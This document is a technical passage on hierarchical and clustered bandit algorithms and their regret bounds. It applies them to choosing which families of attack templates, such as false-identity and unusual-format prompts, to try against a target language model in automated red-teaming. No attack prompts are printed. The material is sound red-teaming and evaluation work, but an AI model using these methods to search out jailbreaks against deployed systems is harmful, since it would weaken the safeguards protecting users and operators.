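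Suppose family C has two templates with success rates of 0.60 and 0.10, and both templates in family D have a rate of 0.40. While the policy tries C's templates equally often, C succeeds 35% of the time and looks worse than D. Later, when nine in ten of C's attempts go to the better template, C succeeds 55% of the time. C's pooled record would lag behind that rate, with about 51 successes in 100 attempts after 20 evenly divided attempts and 80 at the new split.

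The delay can be long because a policy that favors D makes few attempts with C, so it is slow to find C's better template. Agarwal and colleagues use "crossover time" for the point at which the family with the best arm finally gets the highest score. Until then, the number of attempts with that family grows only with log T, so the attempts provide little evidence about which template in the family is best.

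A policy that uses MEAN avoids the delay if (1 − 1/A)δ is less than Δ, where A is the number of templates in the best family, δ is the average amount by which the others in the family fall short of its best one, and Δ is the best template's lead over the best template outside the family. When the family's templates are used equally, its average is (1 − 1/A)δ below its best rate, so a family that meets the condition scores highest from the start, apart from chance. Family C does not meet it, because its average is half of 0.50, or 0.25, below its best rate, and its lead over D is 0.20.

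Strong dominance guarantees that the condition holds, because the best family then has the highest success rate whichever of its templates the policy tries. Drift still complicates the proofs. The allowance in a UCB index comes from a theorem about independent results with a fixed average, but Bouneffouf and colleagues point out that results from a cluster are neither independent nor drawn from a fixed distribution. Their guarantees, and those of Carlsson and colleagues, therefore require additional arguments.

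Another response is to widen the family's allowance. Zhao, Zhang and Li (2022), in *Hierarchical Unimodal Bandits*, study clusters whose arms have an order in which the expected reward climbs to a single peak and then falls. In red-teaming, this might describe one role-play written at increasing lengths. They score a cluster with M attempts by its average reward plus

√(2 log t / M) + (D_H/D_L) × √(log t / M).

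The first term is the usual allowance for chance. The second compensates for the attempts the inner policy used on inferior arms while searching for the peak. D_H and D_L are the largest and smallest allowed differences between neighbouring arms. If D_H is twice D_L, the combined allowance is about 2.4 times the usual one. The larger allowance protects a family like C from early rejection, but the policy also makes more attempts on families with no better arm to find. The red-teamer also has to know the order of the templates and the limits on their differences.

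### How much computation each round takes

In the running example of 100 templates in ten families of ten, flat Thompson sampling makes 100 draws before every attempt. TSC makes 20, ten to choose a family and ten to choose a template within it. Similarly, UCBC computes 20 indices, while flat UCB computes 100.

In each round, TSC makes one draw for each family and one for each template in the chosen family. The total is smallest when there are about as many families as templates in each family. With a million templates in 1,000 families of 1,000, TSC would need 2,000 draws.

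TSMax makes as many draws as TSC and also tracks the best template in each family, which adds little work because only one template's record changes per attempt. Computing the distribution of the maximum takes far more work. A policy that simulated it with 1,000 repetitions for each family would make 100,000 draws in the running example before choosing a family.

These savings matter to an advertiser with a million adverts, the scale that Agarwal and colleagues have in mind, but hardly matter to a red-teamer with 100 templates. A computer makes 100 random draws in a tiny fraction of the time that the attacker, target and judge take to produce text for one attempt. The reason to use clusters in red-teaming is to save attempts on the target.

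### From families to trees

A red-teamer can also group the families. The 100 templates might form two broad groups, one based on false identities and one on unusual formats, with five families in each group and ten templates in each family. The result is a tree whose leaves are the templates, with the groups and families as nodes between the root and the leaves.

Carlsson and colleagues extend TSC to such trees with hierarchical Thompson sampling (HTS). Every node below the root stores a Beta distribution. Starting at the root, the policy draws one value from each child's distribution, moves to the child with the highest draw, and repeats this until it reaches a template. After the attempt, it uses the result to update each distribution on the path.

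For example, suppose families A and B from the worked round make up one group. The group has six successes in 30 attempts, so its distribution is Beta(7, 25). If the policy goes from the root to this group, then to B and B2, and the attempt succeeds, it makes three changes:

- The group goes from Beta(7, 25) to Beta(8, 25).
- Family B goes from Beta(3, 9) to Beta(4, 9).
- Template B2 goes from Beta(3, 4) to Beta(4, 4).

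No other node changes. With two groups, five families per group and ten templates per family, HTS makes 17 draws per round. A balanced binary tree would need at most 14 for the same 100 templates, since seven levels are enough to reach them all.

UCT, short for "UCB applied to trees", follows the same procedure with indices in place of draws. Kocsis and Szepesvári introduced it in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning* (2006) for problems such as choosing moves in a game, where each level of the tree is one decision. Each node stores the number of visits it has had and the average reward of all the attempts that passed through it. In the usual form, a node with average reward X and *n* visits, whose parent has had *p* visits, has the index

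X + √(2 log p / n).

UCT uses the parent's visit count where UCBC uses the total number of attempts. Before attempt 31 in the worked round, B2 has an index of 1.57 under UCBC but 1.36 under UCT, because family B has had only ten visits. If a family goes unvisited for hundreds of attempts, the allowances inside it keep growing under UCBC but stay the same under UCT. UCBC therefore explores the family more widely when it returns.

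UCT averages results at every level, so drift affects every level, and the averages higher up cannot settle until the choices below them do. Kocsis and Szepesvári deal with this by multiplying the allowance by a constant, and prove that the probability of choosing the wrong action at the root eventually falls to zero. Their proof does not guarantee that the probability becomes small in a practical amount of time for a red-teamer.

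### How one wrong turn hides a subtree

A flat policy compares draws from every template in every round. An untried template has the distribution Beta(1, 1), so half of its draws are above 0.50, and the policy will soon try it. In a tree, the policy draws a value for the template only after choosing every node above it.

Suppose there are two groups of 50 templates. Group 1 has one template with a success rate of 0.60 and 49 with a rate of 0.10. Every template in group 2 has a rate of 0.30. If a policy tries ten randomly chosen templates from group 1 once each, all ten attempts fail about 31% of the time. Meanwhile, group 2 has six successes in 20 attempts, which is the expected number.

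The ten failures of other templates in group 1 would then reduce HTS's probability of choosing that group to only 0.035. If the excellent template is still untried and has a one-in-50 chance of selection within the group, the policy will play it in about one round in 1,450. As group 2's record grows and its draws settle close to 0.30, the chance of returning to group 1 falls to about one in 50 per round and stays there until one of those visits changes group 1's record.

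Carlsson and colleagues note that HTS discards all the arms in a subtree once another subtree looks better, which saves many attempts if the tree is well ordered. Their guarantee for HTS assumes strong dominance at every level along the path to the best arm, an assumption they consider too strong for trees in general but perhaps reasonable for shallow ones. But in their simulation of a deep tree that groups arms with very different success rates near the top, HTS and UCT both keep losing reward at a steady rate, while TSC, which uses a single layer of clusters, does not.

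In *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (2007), Coquelin and Munos show how bad the problem can get, using a tree with D levels in which one path leads to a reward of 1. A wrong turn at the first junction on that path immediately gives a reward of 1 − 1/D, a wrong turn at the second gives 1 − 2/D, and so on. Until the policy reaches the end of the right path, every reward it has found beyond the first junction is lower than the reward for turning off there, so it spends most of its attempts on the first wrong turn. The same thing happens at every later junction.

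*Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (Orseau and Munos, 2024) corrects an error in the original proof and calculates how long the search takes. For a variant of UCT with a wider allowance, the number of visits needed at one junction is roughly the square of the number needed at the next, divided by a factor that depends on the tree's depth. With 25 levels, the variant needs more than 10^100 attempts to find the best reward, while trying every branch of a full tree of that depth would take about 34 million attempts. The lower bound for standard UCT grows even faster with depth.

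Red-teamers are unlikely to build a 25-level tree of attacks, and Coquelin and Munos chose the rewards to mislead the policy. Two or three levels cannot produce delays that long. But the example shows that the harm from adding levels can outweigh the small saving in computation.

One of several remedies in the same paper widens the allowance for nodes near the root, where averages take longest to settle. In a tree with three levels of two-way choices, the main multiplier on a node just below the root would be about 9.2 times that on a leaf. The wider allowance prevents disastrous delays, but it also makes the policy divide its attempts almost equally between the top branches for a long time, even if one is clearly worse.

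Another remedy gives each node the highest index among its children, so a promising template's index is passed up to the root. The policy then always chooses the template with the highest index overall, just as a flat UCB policy would, so it gains nothing from grouping templates into families.

Coquelin and Munos therefore propose a compromise called the Bandit Algorithm for Smooth Trees, or BAST. It assumes a known limit δ on how far any leaf under a good node can fall below the best leaf there, much like a limit on the width of a family. A node's index is the smaller of two numbers:

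- the highest index among its children, or
- the node's own average reward, plus δ, plus an allowance based on all its visits.

Suppose a family of ten templates has ten successes in 100 attempts, ten attempts per template, and δ is 0.05. With BAST's formula for the allowance, set for 95% confidence over the 111 nodes of the running example, the best template's index is at least 0.91 because the allowance is large after only ten attempts. The family's average of 0.10, plus δ and the family's allowance of 0.30, gives 0.45, and BAST uses this lower value. The policy can then reject the family much sooner than a flat policy could reject its ten templates separately. As with the width limit β, a δ that is too small can make the policy reject a family that contains an excellent template.

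## Pooling evidence across the attacks in a cluster

A cluster-then-arm policy uses a family's results to choose the family, but then scores each template only on its own results. If one template has had a single attempt and the other nine in its family have had ten each, those 90 results do not affect its estimate. Other policies score each template using results from the whole family, which statisticians call pooling. Researchers developed these policies for uses such as pricing and film recommendation, and none of the work below tests a language model.

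### One record for the whole family

Under the equal-rate assumption, a family is in effect one arm, so a policy can combine the results of all the family's templates, which is called complete pooling. In the running example, the policy would keep ten records instead of 100 and run UCB or Thompson sampling with each family as an arm. After choosing a family, it could play any template in it. A template that joins the family halfway through the run would start with the family's full record.

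TSC keeps the same family records but also keeps separate template records, so it can move towards a better template if there is one. Complete pooling cannot do this, however long the run lasts. *Mixed-Effect Thompson Sampling* (Aouali, Kveton and Katariya, 2022) raises the same objection to a film recommender that learns one rating per category and applies it to every film in that category.

### Estimating a shared parameter

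A policy can still pool results from templates with different success rates if each rate is a known function of one hidden parameter, θ. For example, in a family of two templates, X has a success rate of θ and Y has a rate of 1 − θ. Y has succeeded in 30 of 100 attempts and X in 2 of 10.

Wang and colleagues call their policy for this model UCB-g. It estimates θ from the family's most-played template alone, which here is Y, so the estimate is 1 − 0.30 = 0.70. The policy scores the family by the highest success rate it predicts for any member, 0.70 for X, plus an allowance for uncertainty that shrinks as the family's attempts accumulate. If this family has the highest score, the policy plays X, with no further allowance for uncertainty about individual templates. X's own poor results do not affect the estimate until X has had more attempts than Y, which could take another 90 attempts.

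Singh and colleagues use every result in their policy, UCB-D. Successes with X and failures with Y both point to a high θ, so the maximum likelihood estimate, the value that makes the results most probable, is (2 + 70)/110 = 0.65. UCB-D then finds all the values of θ that are close enough to this estimate. With yes-or-no results, it keeps a value θ if

Σ (N_a/N) × D(μ_a(θ̂), μ_a(θ)) ≤ √(κ log t / N),

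where θ̂ is the estimate, N_a is the number of attempts with template *a*, N is the family's total and κ is a constant that the user sets. A template's index is the highest success rate it could have for any θ in this range, and the policy plays the template with the highest index across all families. An attempt with Y therefore narrows the range for X as well.

The range is wide, however. With κ = 1 and 500 attempts so far across all families, it runs from 0.32 to 0.91, which gives X an index of 0.91 and Y an index of 0.68. Flat KL-UCB, which uses only each template's own results, would give them 0.73 and 0.47. Because of the square root in the formula, halving the width of the range takes about 16 times as many attempts, while KL-UCB needs about four times as many. A smaller κ would narrow the range, but the proof of UCB-D's guarantee requires κ to exceed a certain constant.

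With pooling, a policy could also play a weak template because its results give a lot of information about the others. Policies that always play the template with the highest index never choose one for this reason. Singh and colleagues cite a 2017 result by Lattimore and Szepesvári that neither optimistic indices nor Thompson sampling can, in general, reach the lowest possible long-run regret when arms depend on shared parameters.

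### The Clus-UCB index

Gore and Chaporkar need no formula linking the templates, only a limit β on the width of each family. Write p_a for the observed success rate of template *a*. Before attempt *t*, its Clus-UCB index is the highest rate q for which

N_a × D(p_a, q) + Σ N_b × D⁺(p_b, q − β) ≤ log t + c log log t,

where the sum runs over the template's siblings *b*, and c is a constant of at least 5. D⁺ is the same divergence as D when p_b is below q − β, and zero otherwise.

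The index is the highest rate this template could plausibly have, given its own results and the rule that no sibling's rate is more than β below it. The first term measures how badly a rate of q fits the template's own results. If the template's rate were q, every sibling would have a rate of at least q − β. The other terms measure how badly that fits the siblings' results. The left side grows with q, so a program can find the index by binary search.

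Suppose 1,000 attempts are spread evenly over the 100 templates, and every template in an inferior family has one success in its ten attempts. The table gives the index of each template in that family, first with an allowance of log t alone and then with the full allowance for c = 5.

| Width limit β | Index with log t | Index with full allowance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.39 |
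| 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.89 |

At β = 1, q − β is never positive, so the sibling terms vanish and the index is that of flat KL-UCB with the same allowance. At β = 0, the condition becomes 100 × D(0.10, q) ≤ log t + c log log t, the same as for a single arm with ten successes in 100 attempts. If the siblings' observed rates differ by chance, the index at β = 0 is lower than the pooled index, because those differences use up part of the allowance.

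Pooling helps most when a template has few attempts. Clus-UCB starts by trying every template once. If one template in this family had failed its only attempt while its nine siblings had each succeeded once in ten attempts, flat KL-UCB would give it an index of 0.999 and soon try it again. Clus-UCB, with β = 0.05 and an allowance of log t, would give it an index of 0.30.

The siblings' results can only lower a template's index. Suppose a template has failed all ten of its attempts, while each of its nine siblings has succeeded in six of ten. With β = 0.05, the siblings' results suggest that its true rate is about 0.55 or higher. With an allowance of log t, its index is still only 0.50, the same as under flat KL-UCB, because the sibling terms are zero for every q up to 0.65. Clus-UCB therefore saves attempts by rejecting weak families. Gore and Chaporkar find that grouping makes no difference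 to long-run regret within the best family.

The second column of indices in the table shows the effect of the 5 log log t term used in the proof. After 1,000 attempts, this term is 9.7 while log t is 6.9, and it remains larger than log t until about 330,000 attempts. Some extra allowance is necessary because the left side of the condition adds up the chance deviations of every template in the family. But a red-teamer with a few thousand attempts would be working in the range where this correction matters most.

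### Partial pooling

A width limit is a hard rule, whereas a hierarchical Bayesian model treats similarity as a matter of degree. The model assumes that the success rates in a family come from a common distribution, and it combines each template's own record with an estimate of that distribution based on the family's results.

Say the family's distribution is Beta(2, 8), which has a mean of 0.20, and one template has succeeded in three of its first five attempts. Its posterior distribution, the one that takes the results into account, is Beta(5, 10), with a mean of 5/15, or 0.33. This lies between the family's 0.20 and the template's own 0.60. Statisticians call this pull towards the family's mean shrinkage. In general, a template with S successes in N attempts has the estimate

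(κφ + S) / (κ + N),

where φ is the family's mean and κ now stands for the strength of the prior, the sum of the two numbers in the Beta distribution. The family counts as κ extra attempts, ten in this case, so the template's own record has a weight of 5/15. After 30 successes in 50 attempts, it would have a weight of 50/60 and the estimate would be 0.53.

The right pooling strength depends on how much the rates in the family vary. If κ were 100, the template with three successes in five would have an estimate of 0.22, close to complete pooling. If κ were 1, the estimate would be 0.53, close to the template's own rate of 0.6. The policy can learn φ and κ from the results by giving each a prior distribution too. High values of κ become more probable when the templates' observed rates differ no more than chance would explain, and low values become more probable when they differ by more.

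A tutorial for the statistics program Stan applies this model to 18 baseball players from the 1970 season, using each player's first 45 turns at bat to estimate how often he gets a hit. The last column is the root-mean-square difference between these estimates and the players' hit rates over the rest of the season, calculated from the tutorial's data.

| Method | Highest estimate | Lowest estimate | Error over the rest of the season |
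|---|---|---|---|
| Each player's own record | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.069 |
| Partial pooling | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.042 |
| Complete pooling | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.040 |

Both kinds of pooling are far more accurate than separate estimates. Complete pooling is slightly better overall because the players' true rates are close together, but it is worse for Roberto Clemente, who had the best start, with 18 hits in 45 at-bats, and then hit at a rate of 0.35. Partial pooling estimated his rate at 0.32 and complete pooling at 0.27. A red-teamer looking for one exceptional template has reason to care more about an error like that than about the average error.

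κ is hard to estimate precisely from these data. Its 80% interval runs from about 25 to 211, so the right weight for a player's own 45 attempts could be anywhere from 64% to 18%. A family of ten templates with ten attempts each would usually give an even less precise estimate.

### Thompson sampling with a family distribution

Partial pooling gives estimates, and a policy still has to choose the next attack. With the Beta model, Thompson sampling takes three steps before each attempt:

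1. For each family, draw a mean φ and a strength κ from their posterior distribution, given all the family's results.
2. For each template in the family, draw a success rate from Beta(κφ + S, κ(1 − φ) + N − S).
3. Play the template with the highest draw across all families.

*Hierarchical Bayesian Bandits* (Hong, Kveton and colleagues, 2022) formalises this two-stage draw for a set of related tasks, each a whole bandit problem, such as recommending products to one user. In red-teaming, the tasks could be different targets. A template's success rate on each target would vary around an average for that template, and tests on one target would improve the starting estimates for the next.

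Aouali and colleagues use the same structure for arms in categories, but also let an arm belong to several categories. The estimate for a template that combines a false identity with an unusual format could then use results from both families, with known weights for each family's contribution. They show that the two-stage draw is equivalent to drawing each arm's value from its exact posterior. TSC lacks this property because it uses the family's distribution only to choose a family.

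The exact calculations are simple if rates and results follow normal distributions. For yes-or-no results, Aouali and colleagues use a logistic model, which converts any real number into a probability, and approximate its posterior. The Beta model also needs an approximation, such as simulation, to draw φ and κ.

The normal version shows how a policy should spread its attempts if it wants to learn about a family. For Hong and colleagues, each task acts as one observation of the shared mean, with variance

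σ₀² + σ²/N,

where σ₀ is the standard deviation of the true rates and σ is the noise in a single result. The same formula applies to templates in a family. If σ₀ is 0.10 and σ is 0.40, then 160 attempts with one template determine the family's mean with a standard error of about 0.10. Spreading them over ten templates reduces the error to about 0.04. More attempts with the one template could never bring it below 0.10, because a perfectly measured template is still only one member of the family.

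### Murphy sampling

A red-teamer who believes that one family dominates the rest can build that belief into the random draws. Kaufmann, Koolen and Garivier (2018) introduced the method in *Sequential Test for the Lowest Mean* for a different problem, deciding whether the lowest mean among several arms is below a threshold. Their policy draws only sets of means whose lowest is below the threshold, even when the true lowest mean is not. They named it Murphy sampling, after Murphy's law, because it always draws from the worst case.

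Jedor and colleagues adapt Thompson sampling to ordered clusters. Like flat Thompson sampling, their policy draws a rate for every arm from that arm's posterior. But it redraws the whole set until one cluster dominates all the others, and then plays the arm with the highest draw.

Suppose families A and B have two templates each and the policy requires strong dominance. It would reject draws of 0.35 and 0.12 for A and 0.42 and 0.05 for B, because neither family's draws are all higher than the other's. It would accept draws of 0.30 and 0.15 for A and 0.12 and 0.08 for B, and play A's first template. Failures with one of B's templates make it harder for B to dominate, so the policy also becomes less likely to play B's other template.

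Repeated drawing is easy to program but can be very slow. Before any results, when all rates between 0 and 1 are equally likely, the policy would accept one set in three with two families of two attacks each. It would accept one in about 10,600 with five families of five, and one in 1.7 trillion with ten families of ten. The running example would need a more efficient way to draw from the restricted distribution. Acceptance becomes more frequent if the results point to a dominant family, and rarer if there is none.

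Kaufmann, Koolen and Garivier report that their tests ended before rejections became impractically common. But in simulations by Jedor and colleagues, the version given the threshold between the best cluster and the rest did slightly worse than the version without it, which they attribute to the rejection step. Gore and Chaporkar suggest a similar policy for width limits, with Beta distributions restricted to rates that satisfy the limit, but leave proving its optimality to future work.

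### Knowledge and computation compared

All the policies need the families in advance. They differ in what else the red-teamer has to supply.

| Policy | Further knowledge required | Work before each attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Complete pooling | That rates within a family are equal | One index or draw per family |
| UCB-g | Each template's function of θ, with limits on its steepness | One estimate of θ and one index per family |
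| UCB-D | Each template's function of θ, and a value for κ | A fit to each family's results and a search per template |
| Clus-UCB | An upper limit on each family's width | A binary search per template, using its siblings' records |
| Hierarchical Thompson sampling | The shape of the family distribution and priors for its parameters | A draw of each family's parameters, often by simulation, and one draw per template |
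| Murphy sampling | The type of dominance | Draws for every template, repeated until a set fits |

For Clus-UCB, a search to four decimal places takes about 14 steps. With 100 templates in families of ten, this requires about 14,000 evaluations of the divergence, which together take far less time than getting one answer from the target. Gore and Chaporkar still updated their indices only once every 50 attempts, to speed up simulations of a million attempts. For a red-teamer, computing time rules out only Murphy sampling by simple rejection, so the choice among the other methods depends on what the team knows about its templates.

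## What the regret bounds guarantee

In the running example, a flat policy must eventually lose about 155 log T successes. Knowing the families can reduce this loss, and several theorems quantify the reduction. Some are lower bounds on what any policy must lose under a given assumption about the families, and others are upper bounds on the loss of one particular policy. Most describe regret as T goes to infinity, so a red-teamer also needs to know how large T must be before the bounds are useful.

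### What an ordering of families can save

A flat policy has to keep testing a weak template to rule out the possibility that it is the best. An assumption about the families excludes some of these possibilities in advance, so the policy needs no attempts to rule them out. Jedor and colleagues calculate how much this reduces regret under each of their three orderings, for normally distributed rewards with variance 1. Without an ordering, a template that falls short of the best one by Δ adds 2/Δ × log T to the regret.

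If the red-teamer knows a success-rate threshold that separates the best family from the rest, only the templates in the best family add to the lower bound on regret. The policy plays the best template so often that it learns that template's success rate with almost no added regret. A rate above the threshold proves that the template's family is the best one and rules out the others.

Under strong dominance, the threshold is unknown, and each inferior family adds one term to the regret bound, equal to 2/Δ for its worst template. With ten families of ten templates each, the bound has at most 18 terms, while a flat policy's could have 99.

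Under strong dominance, results from any one template can rule out its whole family, and a policy should reject a family by playing its worst template. A very weak template loses more successes per attempt, but the loss grows only in proportion to its gap from the best template, while the evidence grows with the square of that gap. The same holds for yes-or-no results. Suppose the best template has a success rate of 0.30 and an inferior family contains templates with rates of 0.20 and 0.05. An attempt with the 0.20 template loses 0.10 successes and supplies 0.026 units of evidence. An attempt with the 0.05 template loses 0.25 successes and supplies 0.20 units, so it loses about a third as many successes per unit of evidence.

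A real policy has no advance information about which template is worst, and Jedor and colleagues say there is no guarantee that a policy with good finite-time behaviour can reach this bound. Judging a family by its worst template would also be a reckless way to test a target, because if strong dominance is false, the policy will never try an excellent template in the same family.

First-order dominance reduces regret much less. Jedor and colleagues give a formula for two families of two arms whose rates interleave. Suppose a judge gives graded scores with variance 1, family A's templates average 1.0 and 0.6, and family B's average 0.8 and 0.0. Without an ordering, the three inferior templates add 5 log T, 10 log T and 2 log T to the regret, for a total of 17 log T. First-order dominance multiplies the term for B's better template by 0.69 and leaves the other two unchanged, which lowers the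 total to 13.9 log T. Regret falls because B could be the better family only if its second template were at least as good as A's second, and results from those two templates are evidence against that.

### The guarantee for two-level Thompson sampling

TSC, the two-level version of Thompson sampling, has an upper bound under strong dominance. Carlsson and colleagues wanted to reuse the theorem for flat Thompson sampling, but it requires each arm to have a fixed success rate, and a family's rate drifts. They therefore compare each family with an imaginary arm whose rate is fixed. The stand-in for the best family has the rate of that family's worst template, and the stand-in for an inferior family has the rate of its best template. The real best family does at least as well as its stand-in and the real inferior family does no better than its own. TSC therefore chooses an inferior family C at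 most about

log T / D(highest rate in C, lowest rate in the best family)

times. Without strong dominance the argument fails, because the inferior family's stand-in could have the higher rate.

Each of these attempts loses at least Δ_C, the difference between the best rate overall and the highest rate in C. Adding the cost of finding the best template within its own family gives the bound:

R(T) ≲ log T × [ Σ Δ_C / D(highest in C, lowest in best family) + Σ (μ* − μ_a) / D(μ_a, μ*) ],

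where the left-hand sum runs over the inferior families and the right-hand sum over the inferior templates in the best family.

In the running example, every template in the best family has a rate of 0.30, so the right-hand sum is zero. Each of the nine inferior families adds 1.72 log T to the regret, for a total of 15.5 log T, a tenth of the flat policy's 155 log T. No policy that relies on strong dominance alone can achieve lower regret in the long run.

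Clustering reduces regret by much less if the templates in the best family have different success rates. If one has a rate of 0.30 and the other nine have a rate of 0.20, the family's stand-in has a rate of 0.20, which is harder to distinguish from the inferior families' 0.10. The evidence per attempt falls from 0.116 to 0.037 units, so the nine inferior families add 49 log T to the regret. Finding the best template among its siblings adds another 35 log T, for a total of 84 log T. A flat policy's regret is 190 log T, about 2.3 times as much.

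The table repeats the calculation for other rates. Every figure is a multiple of log T. The last column gives Carlsson and colleagues' lower bound for any policy under strong dominance.

| Rate of the other nine templates in the best family | Flat policy | TSC, upper bound | Any policy, lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 155 | 15.5 | 15.5 |
| 0.25 | 228 | 98 | 88 |
| 0.20 | 190 | 84 | 50 |
| 0.15 | 177 | 187 | 38 |

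At 0.25, most of TSC's regret (73 of the 98) comes from distinguishing the best template from nine that are nearly as good. A flat policy incurs this regret too.

At 0.15, TSC's bound is worse than the flat policy's, even though the best family still strongly dominates the others. TSC might not lose more in practice, because the proof assumes it always plays the best family's worst template. Once TSC favours the 0.30 template, the family's observed success rate moves towards 0.30 and the inferior families become easier to reject. The gap between 187 and 38 is too wide for the theorems to settle much in this case.

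The leading term depends on how far the success rate of the best family's weakest template exceeds those of the other families, not on the widths of the inferior families. A red-teamer cannot check this gap before the run without already knowing which family is best.

### The guarantee with a width limit

Clus-UCB relies on a width limit β and needs no ordering of the families. Gore and Chaporkar derive a lower bound for this setting by comparing two ways to reject an inferior family. A policy can test all its templates, or it can test only the worst one and use the width limit to rule out the rest. For each template *a* in the family, let

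b_a = D⁺(μ_a, μ* − β) and α_a = D(μ_a, μ*) − b_a.

Here b_a is the evidence that one attempt with *a* supplies against the possibility that a sibling is the best template, and α_a is the further evidence it supplies against *a* itself. The two costs, as multiples of log T, are:

- **Testing every template:** Σ (μ* − μ_a) / (α_a L), where L = 1 + Σ b_a/α_a.
- **Testing only the worst template:** (μ* − μ_min) / b_min, where μ_min is the family's lowest rate.

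For each family, the lower bound uses the smaller of the two regret terms. The upper bound for Clus-UCB always uses the regret from testing every template, because the policy tests them all. Both bounds then add the usual regret from finding the best template within its family.

In the running example, testing every template is never the more expensive option, so the two bounds agree. The regret depends heavily on β:

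| Width limit β | Clus-UCB regret |
|---|---|
| 0 | 15.5 log T |
| 0.05 | 23 log T |
| 0.10 | 40 log T |
| 0.20 or more | 155 log T |

The saving disappears at 0.20 because a template with a rate of 0.10 could then have a sibling with a rate of 0.30.

If the other nine templates in the best family have a rate of 0.20, that family's limit must exceed 0.10. With β = 0.11 for every family, Clus-UCB's bound is 81 log T, almost the same as TSC's 84 log T, although the two policies rely on different assumptions.

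The lower and upper bounds differ if one template in a family can be tested with much less regret than the rest. Suppose an inferior family has one template with a rate of 0.05 and nine with a rate of 0.10, and β is 0.06. Testing every template adds regret of 2.7 log T, while testing only the weakest adds 1.9 log T. In a run of 10,000 attempts, Clus-UCB would make roughly ten attempts with the weakest template and 12 or 13 with each of the others, about 122 in all. Testing only the weakest would take 69 attempts. Both regrets are far below the flat policy's 16.7 log T for the same family, so the difference matters more to theorists than to red-teamers. Gore and Chaporkar find that testing every arm gives the lower regret in most of their own examples, whose clusters have only two or three arms.

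### How the number of templates returns

The bounds so far depend on the gaps between success rates, which a red-teamer doesn't know. For TSC, Carlsson and colleagues also give a bound stated in terms of the budget, of the order

√( (A + K(1 + γ)) × T log T ),

where A is the number of templates in the best family and K is the number of inferior families. For each inferior family, they divide the best family's width by its separation from that family, and γ is the average of these ratios. The corresponding bound for a flat policy has the total number of templates in place of A + K(1 + γ). With equal rates, the running example has A + K = 19 against 100 templates. Because of the square root, the bound falls by a factor of only about 2.3. The order notation also hides a constant multiplier, so the formula cannot predict the number of lost successes.

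The number of templates in the inferior families still affects the regret bound through its smaller terms. In the full calculation, every template in an inferior family except its best one adds a term proportional to log log T. Carlsson and colleagues drop these terms because log T eventually outgrows them. With nine inferior families of ten templates each, there could be 81 such terms alongside the nine that remain. At T = 10,000, log T is 9.2 and log log T is 2.2, so the dropped terms are not obviously negligible.

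TSC's limit on how often it chooses an inferior family does not depend on how many templates the family has. Each attempt on that family loses at most the difference in success rate between the best template overall and the family's worst. If the best template overall has a success rate of 0.30 and the family's rates range from 0.02 to 0.10, an attempt loses at most 0.28 expected successes, compared with 0.20 for the family's best template. Its weaker templates therefore increase the loss per attempt by at most 40%, whether the family has ten templates or a thousand.

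The proof has a more serious problem. The dropped terms also depend on the gaps between success rates, and the derivation lets those gaps shrink as the budget grows without showing that the dropped terms stay small.

The budget-level bound also appears to conflict with a remark by Jedor and colleagues that, for M families of K templates, the worst-case regret at a finite budget is still of order √(MKT), the same as without families. In their hard case, one template has a slightly higher success rate than all the others, which have equal rates. This case satisfies all three orderings, but the success rates of the other templates in the best family don't help identify it.

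In this hard case, the separation between families is zero, so γ is infinite and TSC's bound guarantees nothing. The two results are therefore compatible. A tiny separation hardly improves the bound. If the best family has one template with a rate of 0.30 and nine with 0.20, and every other template has a rate of 0.199, then γ is 100 and A + K(1 + γ) is 919, which makes the bound worse than one for a flat policy with 100 templates.

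Singh and colleagues prove that the regret of UCB-D, their policy for arms with a shared parameter, is O(K log T) for K clusters. Their lower bound also grows with K log T, and they describe the remaining difference as a factor that does not depend on how the arms are grouped. But the upper bound is proportional to κ, the constant that sets the policy's allowance, and the proof requires κ to exceed a multiple of the largest cluster's size plus *m*, where *m* is at least 4. With N templates in K equal families, multiplying by the number of families gives

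K × (N/K + m) = N + mK.

The bound again depends on the total number of templates. For ten families of ten templates, the expression is at least 140. The O(K log T) result therefore describes how the regret bound grows as a red-teamer adds families of a fixed size. It does not show that sorting the same 100 templates into fewer, larger families would reduce regret proportionally.

UCB-D's bound also divides by the square of a divergence calculated at half the gap between rates, whereas the bounds for TSC and Clus-UCB divide by an ordinary divergence. For equal-rate families with a gap of 0.20, UCB-D's bound allows about 2,500κ log T attempts on each inferior family, compared with 8.6 log T under TSC's bound.

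### More levels in the tree

Carlsson and colleagues extend their guarantee to HTS, the version of Thompson sampling for trees, by applying the two-level argument at every junction on the path to the best template. Only the branches that leave this path add to the regret. A balanced binary tree with 128 templates has seven such branches, while a flat policy would have to reject 127 inferior templates.

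If the red-teamer sorts the ten families in the running example into two groups of five, the example no longer satisfies strong dominance at every junction. The group with the best family also contains templates with a success rate of 0.10, the same as every template in the other group, so the separation is zero. TSC has a regret guarantee of 15.5 log T on these families, but HTS has none.

The guarantee holds again if the other four families in the better group each have a success rate of 0.20. With the same divergences as in TSC's bound, HTS's regret is then at most about 21 log T, compared with 24 log T for TSC and 241 log T for a flat policy. Nearly all the reduction comes from the first layer of families. The second layer adds little and requires a much stronger assumption about the attacks.

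### When the families are not ordered

Bouneffouf and colleagues prove two bounds for their two-level UCB policies, one for well-separated families and one for families chosen by an adversary. The bound for separated families uses the same assumption as TSC's. If an inferior family has separation δ, HUCBC makes at most about 8 log T/δ² attempts on it. In the running example, this limit is 200 log T attempts, or 1,842 at T = 10,000. The limits for nine such families add up to about 16,600 attempts, which is more than the budget. If the target has not changed, past results lower a family's limit almost one for one, so 500 earlier attempts would reduce it to about 1,350.

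In their proof, Bouneffouf and colleagues handle drift differently from Carlsson and colleagues. After each attempt, they subtract the true success rate of the template played from the result, 1 or 0, and add the difference to a running total. Whatever happened before, the next difference has an expected value of zero, so the total is a martingale. A standard inequality then bounds the probability that the total is far from zero. After 100 attempts on a family, for example, the probability that the number of successes differs from the sum of the rates played by 30 or more is at most 0.022. Since every template in the best family has a higher success rate than every template outside it, this is enough to tell the families apart without knowing which templates the policy played.

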